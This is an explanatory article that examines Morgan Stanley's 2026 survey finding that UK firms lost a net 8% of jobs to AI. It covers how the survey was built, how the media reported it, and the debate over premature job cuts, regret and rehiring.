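# Reactions to Morgan Stanley's finding that AI is costing UK jobs

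## What the survey asked and what it found

In January 2026 Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, published a report for investors in which British firms using artificial intelligence (AI) said they had lost a net 8% of their jobs to the technology in twelve months. Firms in Japan, Germany and Australia reported smaller losses, and firms in the United States reported a small gain. Newspapers reported the British figure within hours. Over the following months economists, trade unions, ministers and consultants argued about whether AI had caused the losses and what to do if it had.

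The 8% figure is an average of executives' answers to a questionnaire. Morgan Stanley has not described any check of those answers against payroll records, so its reliability depends heavily on which executives the bank asked, what it counted as a lost job, and how many of the firms were British.

### The firms in the sample

AlphaWise, Morgan Stanley's survey and data team, questioned 935 company executives, according to *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026), the bank's public summary of the results. *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026), a later Morgan Stanley publication about company boards, reports that the interviews took place online in October 2025. The "past 12 months" in the questions therefore covered roughly autumn 2024 to autumn 2025.

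Every firm surveyed had used AI for at least a year. Most had used it for more than two, according to Rachel Fletcher, who co-wrote the report and is the bank's head of European sustainability research, in the Morgan Stanley podcast episode *AI at Work* (2026). The one-year requirement excluded two large groups of employers, those that do not use AI and those that had only just started. Neither group can have lost many jobs to its own use of AI, so including them would almost certainly have brought the average closer to zero. The 8% applies to established users of AI in five industries, not to British business as a whole.

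The five industries were:

- consumer staples distribution and retail, which mostly means supermarkets and other sellers of food and household goods
- real estate management and development
- transportation
- health care equipment and services
- automobiles and components

The industry names come from a standard scheme that investors use to sort listed companies. Morgan Stanley's analysts picked these industries because they expected them to be among those that would benefit most from adopting AI, and because the bank's clients were asking how AI would affect employment there. Surveying industries where a large effect is already expected is a sensible way to catch a change early, but it pushes the average away from what a random sample of employers would have shown.

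Morgan Stanley's profit calculations help to explain why supermarkets and car makers are on the list. The bank calculated that, at full adoption, the savings from AI in staples retail, real estate and transport could exceed those sectors' expected pre-tax earnings for 2026. A supermarket chain has a large payroll and thin margins, so even a modest saving on labour is large relative to its profit. That ratio matters to investors, but it is a poor guide to how easily AI can do the work.

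The survey did not include banking, software or professional services such as law, accountancy and consulting, the office-based industries that dominate most discussion of AI and employment. The bank left them for a second survey, which it reported in May 2026. The January figure therefore does not cover junior lawyers or programmers in those industries.

### Net job loss

The 8% figure is calculated from executives' answers about changes they attributed to AI. It adds the jobs a firm eliminated to those it left empty after people departed, then subtracts new hires, all as shares of the firm's workforce. Because of AI, a British firm with 1,000 staff and average answers would have eliminated or left empty 230 jobs and hired 150 people, a net loss of 80 jobs over the year.

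The figures for each country come from *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”*, an article in the trade publication ITPro. The last row is a simple average of the five countries.

| Country | Jobs lost (% of workforce) | New hires (% of workforce) | Net change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 23 | 15 | −8 |
| Japan | 24 | 17 | −7 |
| Germany | 24 | 20 | −4 |
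| Australia | 24 | 20 | −4 |
| United States | 17 | 19 | +2 |
| Average | 22.4 | 18.2 | −4.2 |

"Jobs lost" is a loose label for the first column. *Global AI job shake-up*, in the personnel magazine HRD, describes the British 23% as roles that companies cut or did not backfill. In the bank's figures for all countries together, executives said AI had eliminated 11% of jobs and a further 12% had gone unfilled. So nobody was dismissed from about half of the "lost" jobs, because the people who held them had already left. Morgan Stanley has not published the same split for Britain, though Fletcher said it had a high level of positions not backfilled.

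After new hires of 18%, the bank reported a net loss of 4%. The separate figures it published give 5% (11 plus 12, minus 18), probably because of rounding. The averages in the table, 22.4% lost and 18.2% hired, differ by 4.2 points, and 22.4% could easily be the sum of two figures that round up to 11 and 12.

Sources disagree on Australia's figure in the table. A digest of the original Bloomberg story, by the reporter Irina Anghel, gives a 2% loss, while ITPro's two figures imply 4%. With a 2% loss, the five-country average becomes −3.8%, which still rounds to the bank's international figure of −4%, so we can't use that figure to tell which is right.

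Britain's last place has more to do with low hiring than with job losses. British firms reported slightly fewer lost jobs than German firms, 23% against 24%, but their hiring was five points lower, which accounts for the whole gap between the two countries. American firms both lost fewer jobs and hired more people than British firms, but job losses varied little among the four countries with net losses.

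Morgan Stanley's wording links the job losses to AI more loosely than the percentages suggest. The bank's written summary describes AI adoption as leading to the elimination of 11% of jobs, while Fletcher's podcast describes AI as having "contributed to" it. A firm that installed AI scheduling software but closed a warehouse because sales were falling could truthfully agree with only the second description. Neither source quotes the question the executives saw.

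### How many of the firms were British

In its article of 5 February, Morgan Stanley said the 935 executives came from the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia. The list omits the UK, which is odd because the survey's best-known result is about the UK. ITPro also named only those four countries when it introduced the survey, then gave the British results.

The omission looks like a slip. Fletcher named all five countries on 20 February, and Morgan Stanley's later publication on boards stated that the 935 interviews covered companies in the UK as well, so the British firms are part of the 935. Neither the bank nor the press has published the British sample size.

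An even split would mean 187 firms in each country and about 37 British firms in each industry. The simple average of the five countries matches the bank's overall figure, which is consistent with either an even split or a sample the bank reweighted.

The missing number affects how seriously to take the ranking. Suppose each country did have 187 firms, drawn at random, and that answers within a country varied with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (a guess, since the bank has published no figure). The margin of error on the difference between any two countries would then be about four points. Britain's ten-point gap with the United States would be well outside that margin, its four-point gap with Germany would be borderline, and its one-point gap with Japan could easily be chance. On those assumptions, the survey supports "worse than America" more strongly than "worst of the five".

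It is also unclear how the bank combined the firms' results. If it gave each firm equal weight, a company with 30 staff affected the average as much as one with 900, so an average net loss of 8% per firm would not necessarily mean that the firms lost 8% of their jobs overall.

### Firm size, industry and experience

Results varied more by company size than by country. Firms with fewer than 49 employees reported a net job gain of 4%, while those with 501 to 1,000 reported a net loss of 15%, the worst of any size band. That 19-point gap compares with 10 points between Britain and the United States. Company size would explain some of the gap between the countries if the British sample contained more mid-sized companies than the American one, but Morgan Stanley has not published the mix of company sizes in each sample.

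Across all countries, car companies reported the largest net job loss, at 10%, while real estate reported a 1% gain. The European results, which must cover Britain and Germany together, were worse. Fletcher put the loss at 13% for cars, 3% for transport and around 6% to 7% for the other sectors. Those include real estate, so property firms in the two European countries were cutting jobs even though the sector grew slightly overall. Fletcher also thought the car figure might reflect persistently weak sales as well as cost-cutting with AI, and the figures for other sectors may also have causes besides AI.

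On which workers lost out, the published accounts do not agree:

- The bank's summary has eliminated and unreplaced roles running highest among early-career employees, whom it describes as people with no previous experience.
- Bloomberg's story, which Insurance Journal reprinted in full, reported that British employers were most likely to cut early-career jobs requiring two to five years' experience.
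- HRreview's *AI leaves UK ‘with fewer jobs than it creates’ as hiring slows*, in another personnel magazine, put workers with two to ten years' experience among the most affected.

Some of this difference may come from comparing Britain with all countries, and some from different questions about cutting, restructuring and retraining. The bank and HRreview agree, though, that people with two to ten years of experience were the most likely to be retrained or moved to other work. Across the whole survey, executives said 27% of employees had received retraining during the year.

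### Productivity

Executives said AI had raised productivity by an average of 11.5% over the same twelve months. Nearly half of the companies reported a gain of between 1% and 10%, about a third reported 11% to 20%, and 14% reported more than 20%. That leaves only a few per cent with no gain. The bank calls the measure "net productivity" but does not define it in its public articles, so it may not mean output per worker. Like the job figures, the productivity figures are the executives' own estimates.

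Most British coverage gave 11.5% as the UK gain, as did Bloomberg, which added that almost half of British firms had done better than that. This is hard to reconcile with Fletcher's account a few weeks later, in which European firms gained 10% to 11%, American firms gained 10.8%, and 11.5% was the average for all countries. HRreview put the British gain at around 11%. The international average may have been mistaken for the British figure at some point before publication. The discrepancy matters little, because the gap between 11% and 11.5% is trivial and British and American firms reported much the same benefit in every version. The story had force because the two groups acted quite differently on hiring despite these similar gains.

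### How the finding became public

Morgan Stanley sent its full report to its clients and shared the study with Bloomberg, which published the British result on 26 January 2026. For the next ten days, nearly everything the public knew about the survey came from that story and articles that followed it.

The Guardian ran a report the same day, and a post on the technology forum Slashdot, *AI is Hitting UK Harder Than Other Big Economies, Study Finds*, linked to it. The Independent's *AI job cuts hitting UK hardest, research finds* (2026) appeared by that evening. Trade publications for technology and personnel managers also covered the story. One of them, ITPro, printed the jobs lost and the new hires for each country, figures that readers needed to see how much the British result depended on weak hiring.

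The bank published its own article on 5 February, the first public source for the number of executives and the results by firm size. In it, Stephen Byrd, the bank's head of thematic and sustainability research, called the findings both an early warning and a likely worst case. The text of the article named Europe as the region with the biggest negative effects but gave no separate figure for Britain. Fletcher's podcast of 20 February confirmed the 8% figure for Britain.

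### The British labour market that week

On 20 January, six days before the story appeared, the Office for National Statistics reported that unemployment was 5.1% for September to November 2025, higher than a year earlier. Its first estimate for December showed 30.2 million employees on company payrolls, 184,000 (0.6%) fewer than in December 2024. The office expected to revise that estimate as more tax records came in.

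Young people were having a harder time, though that month's reports used two different rates of youth unemployment. Bloomberg quoted 13.7%, the highest since 2020. That rate covers people aged 18 to 24, of whom 561,000 were out of work, according to FE News' *ONS Labour Market Data* (2026). The Learning and Work Institute (2026), a research charity, used 15.9%, which also covers 16- and 17-year-olds. That wider rate was the highest in ten years, according to the Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, January 2026* (2026).

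Employers were advertising 734,000 vacancies in the last three months of 2025. This was 69,000 fewer than a year earlier, but the ONS described the total as broadly flat over the latest six periods, after a decline that began in spring 2022. There were 2.5 unemployed people for every vacancy, up from 1.9 a year before. Bloomberg's analysis of online job advertisements found that they had fallen by 37% since 2022 in occupations that AI is likely to affect, such as software development and consulting, and by 26% in other occupations.

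## The early-warning reading and what headlines made of it

Morgan Stanley made a narrower claim than most of the outlets that covered its report. Rachel Fletcher told Bloomberg, in a story that Insurance Journal reprinted, that the findings were an "early warning sign" of how AI was disrupting the labour market. She said the subject had come up in many of her recent conversations with investors. Ten days later, her colleague Stephen Byrd added two reservations missing from the early coverage.

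### The case for treating the survey as a warning

In Morgan Stanley's article of 5 February, Byrd said the size of the net job loss had surprised the bank because its earlier analysis had pointed to AI increasing employment growth. That gives the finding a little extra weight, since it went against the analysts' own forecast. Byrd cautioned that the results probably represented the "worst-case scenario" for the workforce. He added that it was too early to say definitively that AI was one of the main forces behind recent changes in the labour market, though he saw some signals of disruption.

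Fletcher explained the worst-case remark on Morgan Stanley's podcast, *Thoughts on the Market*, on 20 February. Most of the firms had used AI for more than two years, so she thought they probably showed the largest effect on jobs anyone would find at that point. She still called the result an early signal.

The same figure can be both a "worst case" for the present and an "early warning" about the future. Established users of AI have probably lost more jobs to it than the typical employer has, but if other employers follow the same path, their losses will be roughly similar.

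The loss could exceed 8%, because Byrd expected the technology to keep improving rapidly and firms that adopt it later will start with better systems. It also isn't clear that the first five industries were the worst affected. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock* reports that when Morgan Stanley surveyed banking, software and similar industries, the average net loss across all countries was 5%, one percentage point higher than in the first five, although the British loss was smaller.

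Established users will probably show an effect first, because a company that buys an AI system rarely sheds staff the same month. Managers have to find out which tasks the system does reliably and reorganise the work. If they would rather not dismiss anyone, they also have to wait for people to leave. Redundancy figures don't include empty posts, so a survey that covers empty posts can pick up a change that those figures miss.

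National statistics also combine established AI users with other firms. Suppose established users employed a tenth of the workforce and lost a net 8% of their jobs, while employment at other firms stayed the same. National employment would fall by 0.8%, which economists could easily attribute to a weak year.

Evidence from London later in 2026 partly supports this account. The Greater London Authority's *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor’s AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026) describes 21 consultations that city officials held with 182 people from 144 organisations. Some participants spoke of a "hidden labour market contraction", in which firms slow or freeze recruitment but make few visible redundancies. They also said that hiring depended on several economic factors besides AI, which makes it hard to attribute the contraction to AI. The authority's economists put reported AI adoption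 at 26% to 35%, nearly double the level of two years earlier. By that estimate, most employers had not started using AI, so they could not have reached a third year of use.

Early adopters can also be a poor guide to later ones. Firms choose when to adopt AI, and those with the most work to automate, or with the managers keenest to save on wages, have the most reason to go first. A florist who starts using AI in 2028 may find little for it to do. If early and later adopters differ in this way, the later ones will lose fewer jobs than the early ones did.

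The one-year window is another weakness. A company may cut jobs when it reorganises and hire for new work a year or two later, so a twelve-month survey may count the losses but not the new hiring. The survey could also understate job losses because it excluded companies that don't use AI. An early adopter that lowers its costs may win customers from these rivals, which then cut jobs.

Morgan Stanley could test part of the early-warning reading with survey answers it already has. If job losses build up with experience, firms with more than two years of AI use should report larger net losses than firms in their second year. The bank's public summary doesn't include that comparison. It describes AI's impact as "accelerating faster than expected", but a single survey covering one twelve-month period can't establish that. The bank would need at least two measurements from comparable firms to show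 it.

### From firms' answers to a fact about Britain

Bloomberg began its story with the sentence that shaped much of what followed: "The UK is losing more jobs than it's creating because of artificial intelligence". Its reporter credited the claim to Morgan Stanley in the next sentence and used the more careful "British companies reported" in the one after that. Other outlets were looser in their headlines and opening lines:

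- Eastern Eye's *UK workers face highest AI job losses among major economies*, from a newspaper for British Asian readers, has the subheading "British firms cut 8 per cent of workforce due to artificial intelligence".
- Morning Star's *AI is taking more jobs than it is creating, research finds*, from a socialist daily, has "about 8 per cent of positions disappearing".
- eWeek's *UK Leads Major Economies in AI-Related Job Losses, Morgan Stanley Says* (2026), on a technology news site, opens with the observation that AI is supposed to make work easier, then continues: "In Britain right now, it's also making work disappear."
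- The IET, a professional body for engineers, wrote that British companies "have suffered" net losses of around 8%.
- Pound Sterling Live, a currency news site, has the words "AI job loss capital" in the web address of its story on the second survey in May.

Eastern Eye's phrase "cut 8 per cent of workforce" is wrong even as a description of the firms, because the 8% is a net figure and many of the lost jobs were posts left empty. It also presents executives' opinions about the effect of AI as a measurement. ITPro similarly treated the lost jobs as layoffs when it said that higher productivity might be little benefit to "those already laid off".

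Bloomberg's opening and the "job loss capital" phrase have a different fault. They describe the whole country, but the survey covered only certain firms. Its findings could be accurate for those firms even if AI created as many jobs as it destroyed in the rest of the economy.

The articles usually gave the details below the headline. Eastern Eye and eWeek both listed the five industries and mentioned that the firms had used AI for at least a year. But eWeek contradicted itself on how the countries compared. It said British employers were more likely to cut roles or leave them unfilled, then described the British level as broadly in line with other countries. The second statement is correct, since Britain differed mainly in how few people its firms hired.

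The bank is partly to blame. It wrote in its own article that firms with 501 to 1,000 employees "cut 15% of positions", which is also a net figure. It published Byrd's two reservations ten days after Bloomberg's story, too late for the reporters who wrote about the survey in January. Pound Sterling Live did not have that excuse in May, when it opened with Morgan Stanley saying that AI was already driving measurable job losses across advanced economies. It noted only much further down that the bank repeatedly called the change "workforce reshaping" rather than mass unemployment.

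HRD, a personnel magazine, extended the warning from firms to countries. Its article *AI job cuts hit UK hardest* describes Britain as "less an outlier, and more an early indicator" of what many countries will face, because rising labour costs and rapid AI adoption are global. Fletcher had argued only that experienced firms might be ahead of inexperienced ones. The survey offers little support for HRD's version, since American firms that had also used AI for at least a year were adding jobs. HRD also attributed to employers in every country a finding about early-career jobs that Bloomberg had reported only for the UK.

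### Remarks that came from outside the study

Only a few of the people quoted in the January coverage were commenting for those stories. Kate Bell, assistant general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the British union federation, gave the Morning Star a statement calling for workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI. Justin Moy, who runs a mortgage firm in Chelmsford, told Bloomberg that the rising cost of employing people was pushing smaller businesses towards AI and outsourcing. His explanation seems to conflict with the survey, in which the smallest firms reported a net gain in jobs. However, that result covers all five countries, and small British firms may have done worse.

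The best-known names in the coverage, Andrew Bailey, Sadiq Khan and Jamie Dimon, had all spoken before Bloomberg published the figures, and the recruitment company Randstad had already released a survey of workers. The three men and the workers surveyed were describing what they expected or feared, so their views can't confirm that British firms lost jobs to AI in the previous year.

Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, spoke first, telling BBC Radio 4 on 19 December 2025 that Britain needed to prepare for AI to push people out of jobs, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Threatens to Displace Workers, Bank of England’s Bailey Warns* (2025). He said that earlier technologies, going back to the Elizabethan knitting machine, had displaced workers without causing mass unemployment, and that AI would "most likely" do the same. He was particularly worried about the supply of future senior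 lawyers, accountants and consultants if firms stopped training juniors. He also hoped that AI would revive Britain's weak productivity growth. Bloomberg placed his warning beside the Morgan Stanley figures and correctly dated it to the previous month.

Khan, the mayor of London, spoke at Mansion House on 15 January 2026. He warned that AI could become "a weapon of mass destruction of jobs" if its development raced ahead without enough oversight, according to HR Grapevine's *'Weapon of mass destruction of jobs'* (2026). The extracts in City AM's preview, *Sadiq Khan*, are more balanced. Khan argued that AI could transform public services and raise productivity if used responsibly, but that "used recklessly, it could usher in a new era of mass unemployment". The Morning Star's story on the survey quoted the words about mass unemployment but left out "used recklessly".

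Khan was worried about finance, professional services and the creative industries. The January survey covered none of them, so it could neither support nor undermine his warning. City AM also noted that few commentators at the time were linking the rise in unemployment to AI. Most blamed taxes, regulation and changes in the number of people looking for work.

By the summer Khan sounded different. The taskforce he had announced in the speech reported on 21 July and concluded that an AI "jobs apocalypse" was not inevitable, according to Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026). Khan complained that the debate had become "too polarised", with some predicting mass unemployment and others claiming that AI would solve everything. The evidence the Greater London Authority collected for the taskforce showed AI changing tasks and skills more visibly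 than the number of jobs, and did not indicate widespread replacement of workers.

Randstad's survey came out on 20 January, according to Reuters' *Young workers most worried about AI affecting jobs, Randstad survey shows* (2026). Randstad questioned more than 1,700 employees in Britain, and the British edition of its *workmonitor 2026* (2026) reports that 27% were concerned that their job would disappear within five years, while 50% were not. The Morning Star gave the 27% but not the 50%, then wrote that young workers' worries were "reflected" in Morgan Stanley's finding about early-career jobs, as if each survey supported the other. Workers may be right to worry, but they could have given the same answers after reading a few alarming articles.

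Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, was interviewed at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos on 21 January (Pringle, 2026). Asked whether half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would go within one to five years, he replied, "I don't know about that" (World Economic Forum, 2026). He expected AI to eliminate some jobs, change others and probably add some, and guessed that JPMorgan would have fewer employees in five years.

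Dimon's most quotable phrase, "civil unrest", was his prediction for a hypothetical case in the United States in which employers replaced two million truck drivers all at once, and people earning $150,000 a year had to take jobs paying $25,000. He wanted companies to phase in such changes, with retraining and income support. His example was about the speed of change in one American occupation, so it isn't evidence about hiring by British supermarkets or car makers.

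### What the bank's other teams published

Several Morgan Stanley analysts published more reassuring work on AI and jobs within months of the survey. In February, a large team argued in a report that new technologies had changed the labour force for 150 years but "did not replace labor", as Lichtenberg reported in *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won’t let you retire early* (2026) in the business magazine Fortune. Spreadsheets, for example, had reduced the need for some bookkeeping clerks in the 1980s but created new financial professions. The team expected AI to have a similar effect, creating jobs for chief AI officers, specialists in AI governance and "computational geneticists".

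Lichtenberg objected that AI may differ from earlier waves because it takes over thinking and decision-making. He cited a paper published the same day by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and David Autor, who warned that technologies built purely for automation make human expertise less valuable. Even if the bank's team is right about the long run, British firms could still have a net loss of jobs over twelve months, since new occupations can take decades to emerge.

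The February report also contains a figure that casts some doubt on the survey's productivity answers. Of the companies the bank classed as AI adopters, 30% reported a quantifiable financial or productivity benefit by the end of 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. In the survey, nearly every firm reported a percentage gain. The two groups differ, and the surveyed firms had more experience than many adopters, but it is still easier to estimate a gain in a questionnaire than to quantify one for shareholders.

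A March research note came closer to the British result. The bank's analysts wrote that companies have usually needed more staff to increase their revenue, but "AI is changing that relationship" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Morgan Stanley sees AI jobs surge in 3 areas related to AI*). A firm that can grow without recruiting will report few new hires in a survey, and British firms fell behind on new hires.

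Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs* (2026) turned to American data in April and found only modest effects so far. Unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 had risen most since 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accountants and analysts. The pattern weakened when the bank's economists used its own measures of which jobs AI could automate. For exposed workers generally, the effect looked limited once the economists allowed for how different occupations respond to the business cycle, and they thought other shocks to the labour market might shrink it further. Michael Gapen, the bank's chief US economist, said he and his colleagues did not rule out AI breaking with history and producing more extreme results.

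Gapen's team also compared industries. *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the quarter of industries most exposed to AI contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2.4% growth in American productivity during 2025, up from 0.7 points the year before. Employment trends were broadly similar in industries with high, medium and low exposure, though the team warned that this "may change as AI adoption picks up". Lichtenberg summed up the research as "AI isn't destroying jobs", which overstates the evidence as much as the British headlines did, in the opposite direction. In the most exposed industries, output had sped up while employment growth had stalled.

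These American findings don't contradict the 8%, because they concern another country, and American firms in the same survey reported gaining jobs. Byrd's view that it was too early to call AI a main force in the labour market is also close to the economists' "limited disruption so far". But the economists' methods give a reason for caution about Britain, because an apparent AI effect shrank when they adjusted for the business cycle, and nobody has made that adjustment to the British executives' answers.

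The conflict over how much AI has disrupted American jobs is harder to resolve. American firms in the survey said AI had led to job losses equal to 17% of their workforces and hiring equal to 19% in a single year, yet the bank's economists found only narrow signs of displacement in national data. Companies experienced with AI in the five surveyed industries may employ too few Americans to affect the national figures. Or executives may have attributed much ordinary staff turnover to AI, in which case the British answers probably have the same flaw.

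## The charge that executives cut jobs before AI had proved itself

Rebecca Hinds accepted the executives' explanation for the job cuts but criticised their decision to make them. She heads the Work AI Institute, a research group at Glean, which sells workplace AI software. In a statement to ITPro, she argued that executives confuse early spending on AI tools, and staff starting to use them, with "license to reduce headcount", often before showing any real gain in productivity.

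British boardrooms seemed to her "particularly susceptible to cutting first and measuring later". She suggested three possible reasons: pressure from shareholders, orders to save money after economic uncertainty, and a political climate "fixated on headcount efficiency".

ITPro reported that "experts" were warning business leaders that they could be acting too soon, but Hinds was the only expert it quoted on this point. The article also cited the consultancy Oxford Economics, but for the different argument that companies were blaming AI for ordinary restructuring. Glean has a commercial interest in Hinds's warning, though not in dismissing AI, since the company benefits if employers decide that they need to use AI better before they can save on staff.

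Her statement makes three claims, and she gave no figures for any of them:

- **Cuts come before gains.** Testing this takes dates: when a firm installed a system, when it decided to cut, and when output per worker rose.
- **The gains are unproven.** Here researchers would have to measure output before and after, ideally against similar firms without AI.
- **British boards are worse than others.** Someone would have to ask comparable firms in several countries whether they cut before or after seeing results.

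### The reported 11.5% gain

The surveyed firms reported productivity gains averaging 11.5%, which counts against this charge. They also already had experience with AI, so "early tool investment" describes them poorly.

The reported productivity gain is large enough to account for the cuts. If each worker produces 11% more, a firm can keep its output steady with about 10% fewer people, and British firms reported a net job loss of 8%.

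Hinds could reply that the reported productivity gain hasn't been demonstrated. The executives were estimating, and someone who has just cut staff because of AI has a motive to say that it worked. Cuts can also raise productivity by themselves. If a firm of 100 people loses eight and sells as much as before, output per worker rises by 8.7%, even if the AI does nothing and the other 92 are working harder. But American firms reported almost the same productivity gain while adding jobs, which counts against that explanation.

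Research from Hinds's own institute gives her reply some support. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 people who do most of their work on a computer, including 1,500 in Britain. Three-quarters said AI made them more productive, and on average workers thought automation saved them about 11 hours a week, but only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better as a result. The report attributes much of the gap to "botsitting", its term for feeding AI the information it needs, checking its answers and fixing its mistakes. Workers estimated that this took 6.4 hours a week.

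The 13% is a weak measure of company performance, since many employees don't see the accounts and a modest improvement wouldn't count as "significantly better". But the consultancy McKinsey found a similar gap when it asked about profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a worldwide survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Of those who used AI in their jobs, 80% said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, a share that had hardly changed in a year.

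A real gain from AI may not raise profit, for example if a firm passes its savings on to customers or uses the time saved to do better work. But a board that cuts jobs to save money needs the gain to appear in the accounts, and most of McKinsey's respondents couldn't point to one.

### Cuts made in anticipation of AI

The Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (March 2026) gives the results of a survey that separated job cuts that firms made because they expected AI to help from cuts that followed its actual use. Thomas Davenport of Babson College and Laks Srinivasan, the institute's chief executive, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries, including Britain.

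Only 2% of organisations had made large staff cuts tied to AI they had put to work, while 60% had cut staff in anticipation of AI, according to *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* in the personnel magazine HCAMag. The "thirty times" in the institute's headline is the ratio of these two figures.

That ratio is unfair because the 2% covers only large cuts, while the 60% seems to cover cuts of any size, and the report's wording includes "actual or planned" reductions. The 2% would leave out a firm that cut three jobs after installing a chatbot and finding that it worked, even though the 60% would include a company that had only tentatively planned three redundancies for next year.

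The reported hiring figures also conflict. HCAMag reports that 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI, but CFOtech Asia's *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (2026) puts the figure at almost 60%. Perhaps the higher figure combines firms that cut staff with firms that slowed recruitment. Either way, most of the executives said their organisations had acted on what they expected AI to do, which strongly supports Hinds's point about timing.

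The survey supports her less on whether the gains exist. Some 45% of organisations reported a "great deal" of value from AI and another 45% a moderate amount, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet*. Among firms that used AI without assessing the results, only 18% reported a great deal of value, compared with 85% of those that formally reported its value to leaders or outsiders. The institute attributes the difference to measurement. An equally plausible explanation is that companies with good results are keener to report them. ERP Today names the institute's sponsor as Scaled Agile, which promotes its own method for organising companies around AI and so benefits from advice to measure and train more.

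Gartner (2026), a company that sells research and advice to executives, surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. Their companies had revenue of at least $1 billion and were trying out or already using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Companies with high returns from the technology had cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with modest or negative returns.

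If boards had waited for proof, companies with high returns should have cut jobs more often. They didn't, which suggests that many boards decided on cuts without considering results. However, Gartner did not say in its announcement how many of the reductions AI caused, and companies with poor returns may have been cutting because business was bad.

Managers of customer service teams reported much more restraint, though AI chatbots can plausibly take over their teams' work. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) found that only 20% of 321 such managers had reduced staff because of AI. More than half had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) found that 31% of such managers had made AI-related layoffs or planned to by March 2027.

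There is also some evidence for the motives Hinds suggested. CIO Dive reported that nearly a third of chief executives surveyed by Businessolver, which sells employee benefits software, said cutting headcount was their key objective in using AI. Marcy Klipfel, a Businessolver executive, said some businesses cut staff to appease investors. Her opinion is informed, but the survey figure shows only what chief executives wanted from AI, not who was pressing them.

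Cutting jobs before AI has proved itself can be sensible. A manager who expects AI to take over part of a department's work next year can leave posts empty when people leave, and so avoid dismissing anyone later. If the AI doesn't work as well as expected, the firm can advertise the posts again. About half of the jobs counted as lost in Morgan Stanley's survey were empty posts of this kind.

AI also improved quickly while these firms were deciding. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of large companies using AI agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Some cuts that were premature with the systems of early 2025 may have made sense with those of 2026.

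### Regret and rehiring

ITPro supported Hinds's argument by citing earlier research in which British business leaders regretted replacing staff with AI. The figures that circulated about this regret came from Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025). Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, paid for that survey and a second one, *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). Careerminds, which sells a similar product, ran a third, covered in HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*.

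| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, February–March 2025 | 1,163 senior leaders in eight markets, including the UK | 39% had made staff redundant because of AI; 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 personnel managers in the US | 32% of organisations that cut jobs on the promise of AI savings had to rehire |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 personnel managers who had made layoffs in the past year | 32.7% had rehired for a quarter to half of the roles cut, and 35.6% for more than half |

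The 55% is the combined figure for all eight markets in Orgvue's survey, from Canada to Malaysia. TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses who replaced workers with AI regret their decision* presented it as a British figure, but Orgvue's announcement gives the same percentages for the whole survey and no separate result for Britain. The 55% also counts only leaders who had made AI redundancies. Those who had made them and thought some of the decisions wrong were about 21% of all the leaders surveyed. A "wrong decision" might mean cutting too many people or choosing the wrong ones.

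Orgvue's American survey comes closer to what Hinds described. Relying on general assumptions about what AI could do, without analysing the particular roles, is a serious failing, but only 23% of the companies that had made layoffs admitted to it.

Careerminds found far more rehiring than Orgvue did. Its results imply that about two-thirds of employers had refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut. The recruitment firm Robert Half got a result closer to Orgvue's. According to Quartz (2026), the firm found that nearly one in three American hiring managers had cut a job because of AI and then brought someone back for the same or a comparable role.

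The CPA Practice Advisor headline *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* overstates what Careerminds found. Only 8.4% of managers said that their restructuring had delivered what it promised and that they would repeat it without changes. The other nine in ten therefore include anyone whose only change would have been to give staff more notice. Two-thirds said automation had successfully replaced some roles, although only 21.4% said it had done so fully and without operational problems.

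Gartner's widely quoted numbers on rehiring are forecasts. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. In September, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30% of the workers they had laid off because of AI, often at a much higher cost. Gartner analyst Tori Paulman warned that executives who use AI mainly to save money risk cutting "too deep and too soon". The company may be right, but its predictions can't confirm that firms had already made a mistake by January 2026.

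Rehiring matters partly because layoffs are expensive. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that companies spend $1.27 for every dollar they save through layoffs, once often overlooked costs are included. Firms that don't replace people who leave avoid much of that expense, so the figure applies to only some of the jobs British firms reported losing.

Cutting jobs early may also prevent AI's productivity gains. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of employee reviews alongside company accounts and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. They concluded that job cuts make workers feel worse about AI, and that those feelings are among the best predictors of how productive a firm becomes when it uses the technology. If they are right, a firm that cuts jobs first could see no gain from a system that would have worked well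 with a willing workforce.

All of these studies examine whether firms that cut jobs were harmed. The three surveys of regret and rehiring don't cover whether companies that waited wish they had cut jobs sooner, so they can't show whether cutting early was a worse mistake than waiting.

### A bank that reversed its cuts

Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a well-documented example of what Hinds was warning about. TechSpot's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* recounts how the bank laid off more than 40 customer service staff in 2025 and replaced them with an AI voice bot. The bot couldn't do the job as well as the staff had, and the number of calls went up.

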